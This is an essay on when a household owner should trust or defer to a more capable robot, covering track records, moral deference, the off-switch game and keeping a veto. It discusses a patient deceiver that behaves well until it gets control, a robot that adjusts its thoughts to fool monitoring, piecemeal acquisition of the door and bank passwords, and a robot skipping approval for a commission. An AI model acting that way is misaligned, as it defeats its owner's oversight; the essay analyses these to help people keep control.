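| Cost of wrongly acting, if wrongly refusing costs 1 | Always defer | Judge each case | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
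| 15 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 3.69 | 0.95 |

With these error rates, judging is the best of the three policies only if wrongly acting is between about 13 and 22 times as bad as wrongly refusing. The range is narrow because the owner accepts 70 per cent of false claims and 80 per cent of true ones, so their verdict is weak evidence of whether a claim is true. An owner who rejected 90 per cent of false claims would do best to judge at any ratio between about 4 and 152. At a ratio of 100, their expected loss would be 0.69.

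In the boiler dispute, the risks are the other way round, so the owner should shut the boiler down even if they are fairly sure the robot is wrong. With the pension, a bad switch and a missed opportunity could cost similar amounts, which favours deferring if the 95 per cent figure applies to pension advice. The owner could also move only half the money. With the keys, wrongly accepting could be very bad and hard to undo, while an owner who refuses can change their mind next year.

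But if the robot really would run the house much better, an owner who refuses loses that benefit every day, and over enough years the total loss might be large.

### What a good record proves

The obvious source for the 95 per cent figure is the owner's notes. If the robot were wrong 5 per cent of the time, it would pass sixty independent checks in a row only about one time in twenty-two. So sixty correct claims in a row are fairly good evidence that its error rate is below 5 per cent.

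But this applies only to the kinds of claims in the notes. The owner could record results only for claims they could check, so the notes will mostly cover claims where they least need a record. The sixty might be about train times, sell-by dates and a noise in the dishwasher. Some of the skill may carry over, since a robot that reads documents carefully and adds up correctly will probably get the pension fund's charges right, but it is less clear that it can forecast markets. In twenty years the owner may learn how that forecast turned out, if they can tell skill from luck, but the gift will never produce a result to record.

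A long run of correct answers is also better evidence of competence than of honesty. Suppose the owner initially gives the robot an 89 per cent chance of being honest and accurate, a 10 per cent chance of being careless and getting one claim in five wrong, and a 1 per cent chance of being a patient deceiver, which will tell the truth until a lie would gain it something important. For simplicity, assume that neither an honest robot nor a deceiver would make a mistake in the sixty checks. A careless robot would pass them all about once in 650,000 tries, so the owner can practically rule out carelessness. But the chance that the robot is a deceiver has risen slightly, from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

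The owner can make the record more useful by keeping secret which claims they will check, as they kept the coin secret in the test with the two balls. The robot then risks being caught every time it lies. This works against a robot that gains a little from each of many lies, but not against one that plans to lie once, about the keys, because its owner could no longer act on what they found out afterwards.

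### Sceptical theism and the robot that waits

Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the change in a machine that behaves well while people can stop it and behaves differently once they no longer can. A machine with unfriendly goals might detect that it was being tested and behave well in order to be released. This is his answer to critics who say that people could test a machine in a controlled environment and release it once it had behaved well for long enough.

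Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares this answer with an argument from the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering, and that some suffering looks pointless, such as that of a deer dying in a forest fire that nobody sees. Sceptical theists reply that such suffering may have a purpose that human minds are too limited to grasp. Bostrom's reply to the critics has the same form. He argues that people cannot conclude a machine is safe because it seems safe, since it understands so much more than they do.

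Critics of sceptical theism say it proves too much. Someone who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree should obviously help, but a sceptical theist who applied the doctrine consistently would have to wonder whether the suffering served some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may have a similar problem. Bostrom allows that a machine might fail tests on purpose to hide how capable it is. In that case, any existing system might already be deceiving us, including Danaher's examples of Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing computer, Watson.

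One could reject the idea because it creates a doubt that no amount of good behaviour could remove. Engineers rely on past performance all the time, and people plan for tomorrow even though they accept Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise again. Or one could accept the idea and conclude that people should be even more worried than Bostrom is, and should stop all research on AI. Danaher doesn't choose between these responses, but he notes a difference that favours the second. If God made everything, then everything people experience is some evidence of what God intends, whereas people see a machine only in the situations they set up for it. To those who say that AI's benefits justify the risk, Danaher replies that what looks like a benefit in the short term might not be one in the long term.

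The comparison with Hume seems unfair to Bostrom in one respect, because the sun has nothing to gain by rising every day until people trust it, while a machine that wanted the keys would have an obvious reason to behave well until it got them. The doubt need not extend to everything the robot says, since a patient deceiver gains most by lying when its owner can no longer do anything about it. The owner can doubt that the robot's good behaviour shows it can be trusted with the keys and still rely on it for a train time. Unlike the person who finds the child, the owner also has a fairly safe option, which is to keep the veto.

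Danaher mainly complains that the debate gives great weight to merely possible scenarios. The owner can avoid this by asking how likely the deception is. Suppose giving the keys to a deceiver would mean a loss of 1,000 and refusing an honest robot would mean a loss of 1. With a 1 per cent chance of deception, handing over the keys has an expected loss of 10, and refusing has one of 0.99. If the chance were one in a million, the expected loss from handing them over would be only 0.001, and refusing would be silly. The expected losses are about equal when the chance is one in a thousand.

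Sixty or even six thousand correct claims can't lower the owner's estimate of the chance that the robot is a patient deceiver from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, because a patient deceiver would have got them right too. The owner would need evidence about how the robot works, like the Laws of Robotics that let Powell work out why QT-1 had shut him out of the control room. Bostrom suspects that even this could fail, because a smart enough machine might realise that people were monitoring its thoughts and adjust them.

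## Whether one may reject an argument one cannot answer

An owner who can't find out how the robot works can still examine its argument that it should hold the keys. They may spend a week looking for a mistake and find none. According to Premise 4, they then have no good reason to keep refusing. But they might be more confident that the conclusion is false than that every step in the argument is true.

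### Moore's hands

Sceptics argue that nobody can know whether anything exists outside their own mind. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore replied by holding up his hands: "Here is one hand, and here is another." Hands exist outside the mind, he reasoned, so some things do. William Lycan notes that Moore called this proof "perfectly rigorous" but seemed to waver about whether it settled the matter.

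*Metaethical Mooreanism* treats the proof as a comparison. It is more rational to believe that one has hands than to believe all the sceptic's premises together, so at least one premise is probably false, even if nobody can say which. In much the same way, an accountant who sees a £40 million profit in a corner shop's books knows there is a mistake before she has found it. Without the comparison, the proof looks like cheating, since a sceptic will also doubt the hands.

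It matters that the comparison is with all the premises together. If an argument has five independent premises, each 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If the premises aren't independent, the chance could be as high as 90 per cent, when they are all true or all false together, or as low as 50 per cent, when no two are ever false at once and their 10 per cent chances of being false add up. So the owner can find every premise very plausible and still think there is about an even chance that at least one is false.

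That isn't enough to reject the conclusion. In a valid argument, the conclusion must be true if all the premises are, so it is at least as likely as the premises all being true together. Someone who still gives each of five premises a 90 per cent chance can't consistently give the conclusion less than 50 per cent. To reject it, they have to become less confident in the premises, and Moore's reply gives them a reason to.

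Suppose the owner gave each of the five premises a 90 per cent chance before seeing where they led, and treated them as independent of one another and of the conclusion. The robot then shows that if all five are true, the conclusion must be true too. The owner has to rule out the case in which all five are true and the conclusion is false, and keep the relative probabilities of the other cases the same.

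| Confidence in the conclusion before | Confidence in the conclusion after | Confidence in each premise after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 86% |
| 20% | 38% | 81% |
| 5% | 11% | 77% |
| 1% | 2% | 76% |

In the third row, the owner starts 95 per cent sure that the conclusion is false and ends up 89 per cent sure. The argument has more than doubled their confidence in its conclusion, so they haven't ignored it. They still think each premise is probably true and can't say which one is wrong, but they have good reason to keep rejecting the conclusion. Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim.

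QT-1 could have made Moore's reply too. It was more certain that feeble creatures hadn't built it than it was of any evidence the engineers showed it, so it concluded that the evidence must be flawed. The table shows the owner how to revise their opinions, but if they start with a foolish opinion, the revised one will probably be foolish too. An owner who is 99 per cent sure the boiler is safe because it has never killed anyone has this problem.

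Philosophers disagree about how firmly people should hold their initial beliefs. In 2005 Thomas Kelly defended keeping a judgement about a particular case, such as "this is a hand", when it conflicts with a general principle. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* rejects that view and the idea that common-sense beliefs are more plausible than philosophical claims. In *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, Pickavance (2011) also argues that Kelly's case against scepticism fails.

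*Metaethical Mooreanism* extends G. E. Moore's reply to scepticism about the external world into ethics. It argues that someone who knows that genocide for fun is wrong can reject any argument that there are no moral facts. *Using and Abusing Moorean Arguments* (2020) points out that Moore himself didn't argue this way against moral scepticism, though later philosophers have.

The owner's belief that they needn't give away half their savings is much less secure than a belief about genocide. Many thoughtful people would deny it, and the owner benefits from believing it. The robot's argument also has only three premises, which concern the duty to prevent great suffering, what the gift would achieve and what it would cost the owner. An owner who began 80 per cent sure that they had no duty to give the money, and gave each premise a 90 per cent chance of being true, would end up only 52 per cent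 sure.

The pension analysis leaves more room for doubt because small chances of error add up over 300 pages, as they do in obfuscated arguments. The new fund might still be better, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

### Arguments that would convince either way

Moore's reply doesn't help someone who has no firm opinion, or who doesn't trust their own assessment of the premises. Scott Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, defends a different way of rejecting arguments one can't answer. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't understand how he had believed the book. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him that the book was right after all, and he changed his mind several more times.

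Alexander escaped by reading other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, and another to a change in the Earth's orbit. All had seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be right, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what archaeology professors believe. If someone brings him a brilliant argument that they are wrong about the early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

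His reasoning has three premises:

1. In this field, false arguments convince me as easily as true ones.
2. If so, the fact that an argument convinces me is no evidence that its conclusion is true.
3. I have an opinion from some other source that is better than a guess.

He concludes that he should keep that opinion. A second machine's agreement is no evidence if the machine would agree just as often when the robot was wrong, and the second premise holds for the same reason.

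Whether the first premise is true of the owner depends on the subject. It was roughly true of people who discussed unfamiliar science with a single adviser, and of people who heard a model argue for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. It was apparently not true in the quiz, where Claude did better when it argued for the right answer. If the owner were twice as easy to convince of truths as of falsehoods, being convinced should raise their confidence from, say, 20 per cent to 33 per cent. Alexander similarly trusts his own reasoning on most things and reserves his policy for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

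The owner can find out how gullible they are by copying his experiment with the cranks. They could ask the robot to argue for the new pension fund one evening and for the old one the next, without revealing which it prefers. If both speeches are completely convincing, the owner should stop judging pension funds by speeches. (If only one is, the robot may just have tried harder that evening.)

The third premise is easier to overlook. Alexander could safely ignore Velikovsky because he could rely on the archaeologists. The owner can rely on gas engineers about the boiler but has much less to rely on about the keys, since nobody has yet lived for decades with a robot that could overrule them. Moral philosophers won't agree about the gift.

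Sometimes the best source to fall back on is the robot itself. Suppose it has been right about nine in ten financial questions of this kind. The owner should then be 90 per cent confident in the new fund as soon as the robot recommends it, and still 90 per cent confident after reading all 300 pages. They would accept the recommendation because of the robot's record, while ignoring its argument. So Alexander's policy doesn't always favour rejecting the robot's advice.

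### Ignoring evidence against what one knows

An owner could use either defence as an excuse to stop listening. Saul Kripke raised a version of this problem in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published it the following year. If I know something, it is true, so any evidence against it must be misleading. I should disregard evidence I know is misleading, so it seems that once I know something, I may disregard all future evidence against it. *Dogmatism and Dogmatism* contrasts this with the strong intuition that ignoring evidence is always wrong, and with Hume's remark that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence.

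The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the example of someone who knows that their car is in the car park. Doug, a reliable colleague, reports that he saw a tow truck take away a car just like it. By the reasoning above, the owner may dismiss Doug's report as misleading, then a phone call from the towing company, and finally the fact that they can't see the car when they look.

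Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Before Doug tells me my car is somewhere else, I know where it is, so I know that any report to the contrary would be misleading. Once he tells me, I may no longer know where it is, and then I don't know that his report is misleading. Most philosophers who study the question accept this. On this view, an owner who knew in March that the boiler was safe can't use that knowledge to dismiss a meter reading in September.

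Harman's answer leaves some problems. Kripke pointed out that a quick-thinking dogmatist could avoid the evidence while they still had the knowledge, for example by not answering the phone. The answer also doesn't cover evidence too weak to destroy knowledge. Someone who knows a coin is fair will still know it after a short run of heads, but it would be dogmatic to give the run no weight.

Rachel Fraser adds the case of Robert Millikan, who won a Nobel Prize in 1923 after measuring the charge of the electron with tiny droplets. He discounted some droplets because their readings fell too far outside the plausible range, which made his result more precise. In 1978 the physicist Gerald Holton went through Millikan's notebooks and was shocked by how much contrary data he had left out. Fraser sees a vicious circle in this. One could reply that it is reasonable to put aside jigsaw pieces that seem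 to come from another box when most of the puzzle fits together. But an owner who discarded each of the robot's points because it didn't fit their existing beliefs would grow more confident without learning anything.

The owner might still be entitled to refuse to *hear* the robot's case. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people can expect to make better decisions, or at least no worse ones, by looking at evidence that takes no money or effort to get. But his proof assumes they will draw the right conclusions from it, and Alexander's experience with Velikovsky suggests that some people in some fields won't. For them, listening to the robot for another evening might do more harm than good. This doesn't justify refusing to look at a carbon monoxide meter, because its reading is hard to misunderstand.

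Alexander's policy differs from dogmatism because someone following it ignores clever arguments in a whole field, including those for what they already believe. If the owner welcomes a brilliant case for keeping the keys but dismisses an equally brilliant case for handing them over, they are being dogmatic.

### True findings that people refused to accept

A more serious objection is that people who refuse to follow arguments to strange conclusions will miss the strange conclusions that are true. Alexander accepts this. He thinks people without his kind of helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong and get the rest of us to consider it.

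A law student who commented on his essay gave an example in favour of rejecting an argument one cannot answer. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the United States Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed compulsory sterilisation. The student had studied the history and found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for sterilisation. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student thought Butler had been wrong about everything else and might just have been lucky. Another commenter replied that Butler was also the only dissenter in a later case about trying people twice for the same crime, and that the Court eventually adopted his view.

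Ignaz Semmelweis's experience is a case on the other side. In 1847 he made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths among the mothers fell from about 18 per cent in April to about 2 per cent in June. Many doctors rejected his explanation, and he couldn't say exactly what they had been carrying on their hands, because nobody had yet established the germ theory of disease. But they could count the deaths without judging his explanation. A person can distrust arguments and still accept results, so Alexander's policy needn't have kept them from washing their hands.

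This reply doesn't work for moral questions, where there may be no results to count. A slave-owner who couldn't answer an abolitionist might have been sure he was doing nothing wrong, and could have said the argument must have a flaw somewhere. The owner who rejects the robot's argument for the gift can't rule out making the same kind of mistake. They should at least worry when the conclusion they are sure is false would cost them money.

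### A rule for what can't be undone

Besides working out what to believe, the owner could decide in advance how to act, by adopting a rule such as "I will not take a step I can't undo because of an argument I can't check." An owner who follows it can agree that the robot is probably right about the keys and still refuse to hand them over.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes tests in which an AI agent pressed the maintainer of an open-source software project to approve its code. The maintainer rejected the code without needing a better argument, because the power to refuse was enough.

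The owner should adopt the rule before the robot starts arguing, because they may no longer want it afterwards. Suppose the robot argues that a week of conversation will probably change the owner's mind, so they might as well agree now. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that people ought to believe now what they know they will believe later, which seems to support the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this principle needs an exception for times when people expect their judgement to be poor, as they do when they limit how much money they take to a bar. If the owner expects the robot to persuade them whether or not it is right, their future agreement is no reason to agree today.

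A critic might say that nobody can sensibly plan to do what they will later think is a mistake. Gregory Kavka imagined an offer of a million dollars for *intending* to drink, tomorrow, a toxin that will make you ill for a day. You get the money as soon as you form the intention, so by tomorrow you will have no reason to drink. Because you know this today, you can't form the intention. Similarly, an owner who expects the robot to convince them might be unable to intend to refuse.

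But the owner will still have a reason to refuse when the time comes. Even if they are 90 per cent sure that the robot should have the keys, refusing is better if wrongly handing them over would be more than nine times as bad as wrongly keeping them. And if the robot has talked them up to 99.9 per cent, they can remember that they adopted the rule because they expected the robot to be able to make them that sure. They can also make the rule harder to break, for instance by requiring a friend's signature to transfer control of the house.

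The rule gives different results in the four disputes. It allows the owner to shut the boiler down tonight, because they can turn it on again tomorrow. If the robot recommended removing the boiler, the owner should get a meter reading first.

The rule is less helpful for the pension, because the owner can usually move the money back to the old fund, though they can't recover what they lost in the meantime. Some pensions come with guarantees that disappear for good when the money leaves, so the owner should find out from someone other than the robot whether theirs is one of them. If they can switch back, the rule doesn't settle the decision, and they have to rely on the robot's record and whatever they have managed to check.

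The rule is suspiciously convenient in the case of the gift. A charity won't normally return half of someone's savings, so the owner may keep the money and feel prudent. But the people the money would have helped may suffer or die while the owner waits, and they can't undo that either. A rule that counts only the owner's irreversible losses would be selfish. The owner could instead give a twentieth of their current savings each year for ten years, which adds up to half. Each payment would be final, but the owner could stop if they found a flaw in the argument. This is a compromise, because people who need help in the first year would get only a tenth of what the robot recommended.

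The rule fits the keys best, since the robot is asking for a power that the owner couldn't take back. (What the veto is worth to them in other ways is a matter for the next section.)

A robot could get round the rule by asking for one small thing at a time. It might ask to control the heating this month, the front door next month and the bank passwords in the spring. The owner could reverse any one of these decisions on its own, but might not be able to reverse all three if cancelling the robot's access to the bank meant getting past a door the robot controlled. Before agreeing to each request, the owner should check that they would still be able to undo everything they have agreed to so far.

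## What the owner loses by losing the argument

A rule adopted beforehand lets the owner refuse to hand over the keys even when they can't find a flaw in the robot's argument. But the robot may be right that the household would run better if it had the keys, and the owner may agree. According to the second conclusion of the pessimistic argument, the owner must then both accept the robot's conclusion and hand over the keys.

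### Being right and being in charge

An adult who understands the choice can refuse an operation, even if the surgeon is right that it's needed and the patient knows it. The surgeon's knowledge is a good reason to take the advice, but it doesn't entitle the surgeon to operate without consent. The philosopher David Estlund similarly argues that people who claim power because they know best may be correct, but they still have to show what makes them the boss.

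So the step from "the robot is right" to "the robot decides" needs another premise. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, offered the premise that someone has legitimate authority over you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following their instructions than your own judgement. By this test the robot probably has some authority about the boiler, since the owner already has every reason not to be poisoned. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. Most people would apply that exception to choosing a husband or wife, but few would apply it to choosing a pension fund.

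There is a good case for deferring to the robot. In an earlier example, always deferring raised the owner's share of right answers from 77.5 to 95 per cent. If the robot makes about a thousand recommendations a year, deferring would spare the owner 175 mistakes. It would also save nearly 170 hours if the owner would otherwise have argued about each recommendation for ten minutes. People already give up control like this when they pay their bills by direct debit, and few feel less free. An owner who insists on deciding may also put other people at risk, such as guests who could be killed by a leaking boiler.

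The case against giving way holds even if the robot makes no mistakes. Lange warns that blind deference might damage people's intellectual virtues, which presumably include the habit of asking for reasons. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that judgement, like a muscle, improves only with use. He also thought that a person's way of arranging their life is best partly because it is their own. Similarly, someone who wins more chess games by letting an engine choose all their moves has hardly played those games.

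Nearly all the benefits in the first case come from following good advice, which the owner can do without giving up the veto. An owner who always follows the robot's advice still makes each decision, and can reject the advice next time. Giving up the veto improves the results only if the owner would otherwise use it badly.

### What the veto is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot should let a person stop it. The robot can carry out an act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait while the person decides. Its only goal is to do what is good for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

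Suppose, for illustration, that moving the pension has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the owner and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. An owner who never made mistakes would allow the move if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that is unsure whether its act is good or bad always does better by waiting for such an owner to decide, because the owner's answer gives it new information.

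Real owners make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, whether the move is good or bad, waiting is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 when *e* is below 0.4. If the owner tossed a coin, *e* would be 0.5 and waiting for them would be worth only 1. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a similarly simple model of the person, who acts rationally with a fixed probability. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They also give an example of someone who shouldn't have a veto at all, a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

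The more confident the robot is, the better the owner has to be for the veto to pay.

| Chance that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an owner who errs 20% of the time | Error rate at which the veto stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 7 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 1% |

When a good act gains as much as a bad one loses, the veto helps only if the owner errs less often than the robot would by going ahead. A very capable robot would rarely err, so its owner's veto is unlikely to help. The keys are different because the stakes are so unequal. With the earlier figures (a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000), taking them has an expected value of about −9, so a robot that cared about its owner wouldn't take them without asking. It should ask only if the owner errs less than about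 9 per cent of the time, and otherwise leave the keys alone.

The veto also loses its value if the owner always loses the argument. The owner will then allow every act the robot proposes, good or bad, so waiting for them is worth 2, the same as not asking. They still have the switch, but it no longer protects them. Lack of practice could have a similar effect. Suppose an owner who errs 20 per cent of the time stops thinking about such decisions, and after some years errs 45 per cent of the time. The value of waiting falls from 4 to 1.5, which is less than the 2 from not asking, so the robot can truthfully say that the household would do better without the veto.

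### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the calculation above, only the owner could find out whether the act was good. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) allow the robot to know things that the person doesn't. In their example, a person who wants to delete some files knows whether the computer runs an old or a new system, and the robot knows whether the code it has was written for the old or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely.

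| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. Their best policy is then to refuse if the system is old and agree if it is new, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the machine asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, which at worst causes a small loss. So even a machine whose only goal is to help a perfectly rational person will sometimes do better by not asking.

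Garber and colleagues proved that a machine never needs to ask if it knows everything the person knows, and can always leave the decision to the person if it knows nothing they don't. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine ask less often. The household robot reads the post and keeps the accounts, so the main thing only its owner knows may be what they want. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies roughly this situation, in which only the person knows their preferences and only the machine knows how good its proposals are likely to be.

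Garber and colleagues also show that if the robot could tell the owner everything it knew, the owner could safely make every decision. But this assumes the owner can take everything in and reason perfectly about it, which a real owner is unlikely to manage with the 300-page pension analysis.

### Guessing what the owner wants

A robot might learn its owner's preferences well enough to ignore some orders for the owner's good. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that treats each order as evidence of what its owner wants, then does whatever best fits its estimate. They proved that if the owner is not perfectly rational and the robot's model is correct, this robot does better than one that obeys every order. An owner who makes more mistakes eventually gains more from being disobeyed, but the robot also takes longer to learn from their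 orders.

This result depends on the model being correct. If the owner has turned down three high-earning funds because they hold tobacco shares, a robot that considers only returns, charges and risk will blame the refusals on bad judgement and may move the money anyway. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots that left out something the person cared about obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that allowed for extra, irrelevant preferences obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the always-obedient robot.

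Milli and colleagues suggest a probation period in which the robot obeys, say, its first ten orders and checks whether each one fits its model. If many don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

### If the robot wants something else

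All these results assume that the robot wants what is good for its owner. Suppose instead that its maker earns a commission when the pension moves, and has built the robot to count this as an extra gain of *b*. Acting at once is now worth 2 + *b* to the robot. An owner who never errs would allow the move 60 per cent of the time, so asking first is worth 6 + 0.6*b*. If *b* is more than 10, the robot does better by not asking. If the owner errs 20 per cent of the time, that threshold falls to about 4.5. A robot that cares only about the commission never gains by asking, however good the owner's judgement is.

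A programmer's mistake can also cause this problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which an error in describing what people value removes the machine's reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey recommends looking for systems that would obey under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified part works correctly. This supports giving the owner a wall switch that cuts the robot's power whatever the robot has concluded about the owner's judgement.

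The possibility that the robot has other aims is also a reason for a poor judge to keep the veto. If a robot with other aims would propose only acts worth −10, the owner who errs 45 per cent of the time would still stop 55 per cent of them. With the figures used above, this owner should keep the veto if the chance that the robot has such aims is more than about one in twelve.

### Taking a moral conclusion on trust

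In the gift example, the owner might lose something by giving way even if the robot was honest and right. Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that adults who can think about moral questions for themselves have strong reasons to do so. Her example is Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Relying on the friend for this seems odd in a way that asking the friend for a train time wouldn't.

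One explanation is that Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why, so she can't work out what to think about leather or eggs. Another is that moral deference is incompatible with morally worthy action, a view that *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* attributes to both Hills and Sarah McGrath. An owner who gives away half their savings because the robot told them to may be doing the right thing, but they aren't doing it because of the people who need help. Hills's later survey, *Moral Testimony* (2013), also considers whether trusting others about morality damages a person's character, and whether there is any moral knowledge to pass on.

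Sliwa (2012) replies in *In defense of moral testimony* that people take moral advice all the time. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his richer parents to pay more than hers. They ask a friend, partly because a yes would save them money, so they don't trust themselves to be impartial. Someone might also ask a friend who has had more practice at noticing unfairness, just as a doctor shows a difficult X-ray to a more experienced colleague. Sliwa thinks cases like Eleanor's look bad for other reasons. For example, a man beside a lake who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child looks bad because he needed to ask.

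Sliwa's point about bias applies strongly to the gift, because the owner stands to lose money and the robot doesn't. The comparison with Tom and Sara is weaker in another respect, because they already care about fairness and want to know what it requires, while the owner is deciding whether to accept a demanding duty that many thoughtful people deny. Sliwa lists controversy among the things that can make moral deference look wrong.

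In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch goes further and argues that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes a duty, because people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal. They are far from equal when one option costs half the owner's savings. And if giving the money away would be permissible on any view, while keeping it might be wrong, then minimising the risk would favour the gift even without the robot's argument.

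Taking the conclusion on trust seems worse for the gift than for the pension. The owner can leave pension funds to the robot for life because they need only the result, but they need moral understanding whenever they deal with another person without the robot there to ask. Still, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, points out that trusting reliable testimony can be less than ideal without being bad. The owner could make the gift and keep trying to understand why it was right. The robot could help, because unlike Eleanor's friend it has given an argument. The recipients would also benefit just as much whether or not the owner understood. So if the owner had good grounds to think the robot was right, not understanding why would be a poor excuse for keeping the money. At present they don't have such grounds, because the robot has no proven record on moral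 questions.

### How people treat robots at home

In Scientific American, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz describe a small robot they programmed to refuse some orders. Before obeying, it checked whether it knew how to do the task, was able to do it, could do it now, and was obliged to by its role, and whether doing it would break a rule or cause needless damage. When someone told it to walk forward near the edge of a table, it refused because there was nothing ahead to support it. The person promised to catch it, and it walked off the edge into their hands. The robot had no way to check the promise, so it was in much the same position as the owner.

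Researchers also tested how people react to a robot that objects. Participants had to tell the robot to knock down three towers of cans, one of which it said it had built. When it obeyed without protest, everyone ordered it to knock down its own tower. When it said how hard it had worked, then knelt and made a sobbing noise, 12 of 23 people left its tower standing. The robot had no veto, because it obeyed anyone who asked a fourth time. It still persuaded about half of the people it protested to, without giving much of an argument.

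People also do odd things because a robot asks them to. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in a house at the University of Hertfordshire. Each of 40 participants arrived to have lunch with a friend, who was out, and found the friend's robot instead. In one version of the experiment the robot worked properly, and in the other it drove the wrong way and carried out the wrong commands. The robot then asked the visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, for which it gave the password.

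Participants rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but were just as willing to do what it asked. Cision's press release *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* puts the share who followed the robot's instructions at almost 90 per cent, though only 27 of the 40 poured the juice. When Salem and colleagues asked people why they had acted as they did, 26 said something like they were just following instructions, and six expressed regret.

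Eight participants mentioned that they were in an experiment, and others may have been thinking it. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers, who presumably wouldn't let anything terrible happen. The study therefore can't show how owners would treat their own robot after living with it for a year, but it suggests that noticing a robot's faults isn't enough to make people refuse its requests.

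*People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) quotes the engineer Paul Robinette, who says that all the volunteers in a staged emergency also followed a robot's instructions, however badly it had performed before. The researchers suspected that under time pressure the volunteers had treated the robot as an authority. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

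However, a robot may be more persuasive when it isn't in charge. In a later experiment at the University of Toronto, 32 people met a robot called Pepper, which was either the authority in the room or an assistant to a human authority. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that people were more likely to trust its help when it was the assistant. If this carries over to the home, a robot that cooks and does the accounts may change its owner's mind more easily than one that is already in charge.

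### The same adviser in ten million homes

Suppose ten million households own robots that are each wrong about 5 per cent of pension decisions. If the robots err independently, about 500,000 households will choose badly this year. If they all run the same system and give the same answer, there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten million households will choose badly, and otherwise none will. The average number of bad choices is the same, but a country can support half a million households with poor pensions much more easily than ten million.

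Sharing an adviser can also make a group less accurate while making each member more accurate. Take seven neighbours who vote on questions about their street, and who are each right 80 per cent of the time. If they err independently, the majority will be right about 97 per cent of the time. If they all ask the same robot, which is right 95 per cent of the time, each of them will be right more often than before, but their majority will be right less often. (Neighbours who read the same newspaper don't err independently either, so the real loss may be smaller.)

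Owners could partly make up for this by pooling their results. If ten million owners each checked sixty claims, they would have 600 million results, and a fault that appeared once in a million claims would show up about 600 times. An inspector could also test one system on behalf of everyone. But pooled records are no better than one owner's notes at exposing a system that behaves well until it has control.

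Whoever builds the system gains influence that no single owner would notice. If it steered an extra £500 of savings from each of ten million households towards a favoured fund, the fund would receive £5 billion. Briggs and Scheutz warned that a company might use a robot's relationship with its owner to sell things. In politics, Hackenburg and colleagues expect that success in persuading people may come to depend on who has the most powerful AI.

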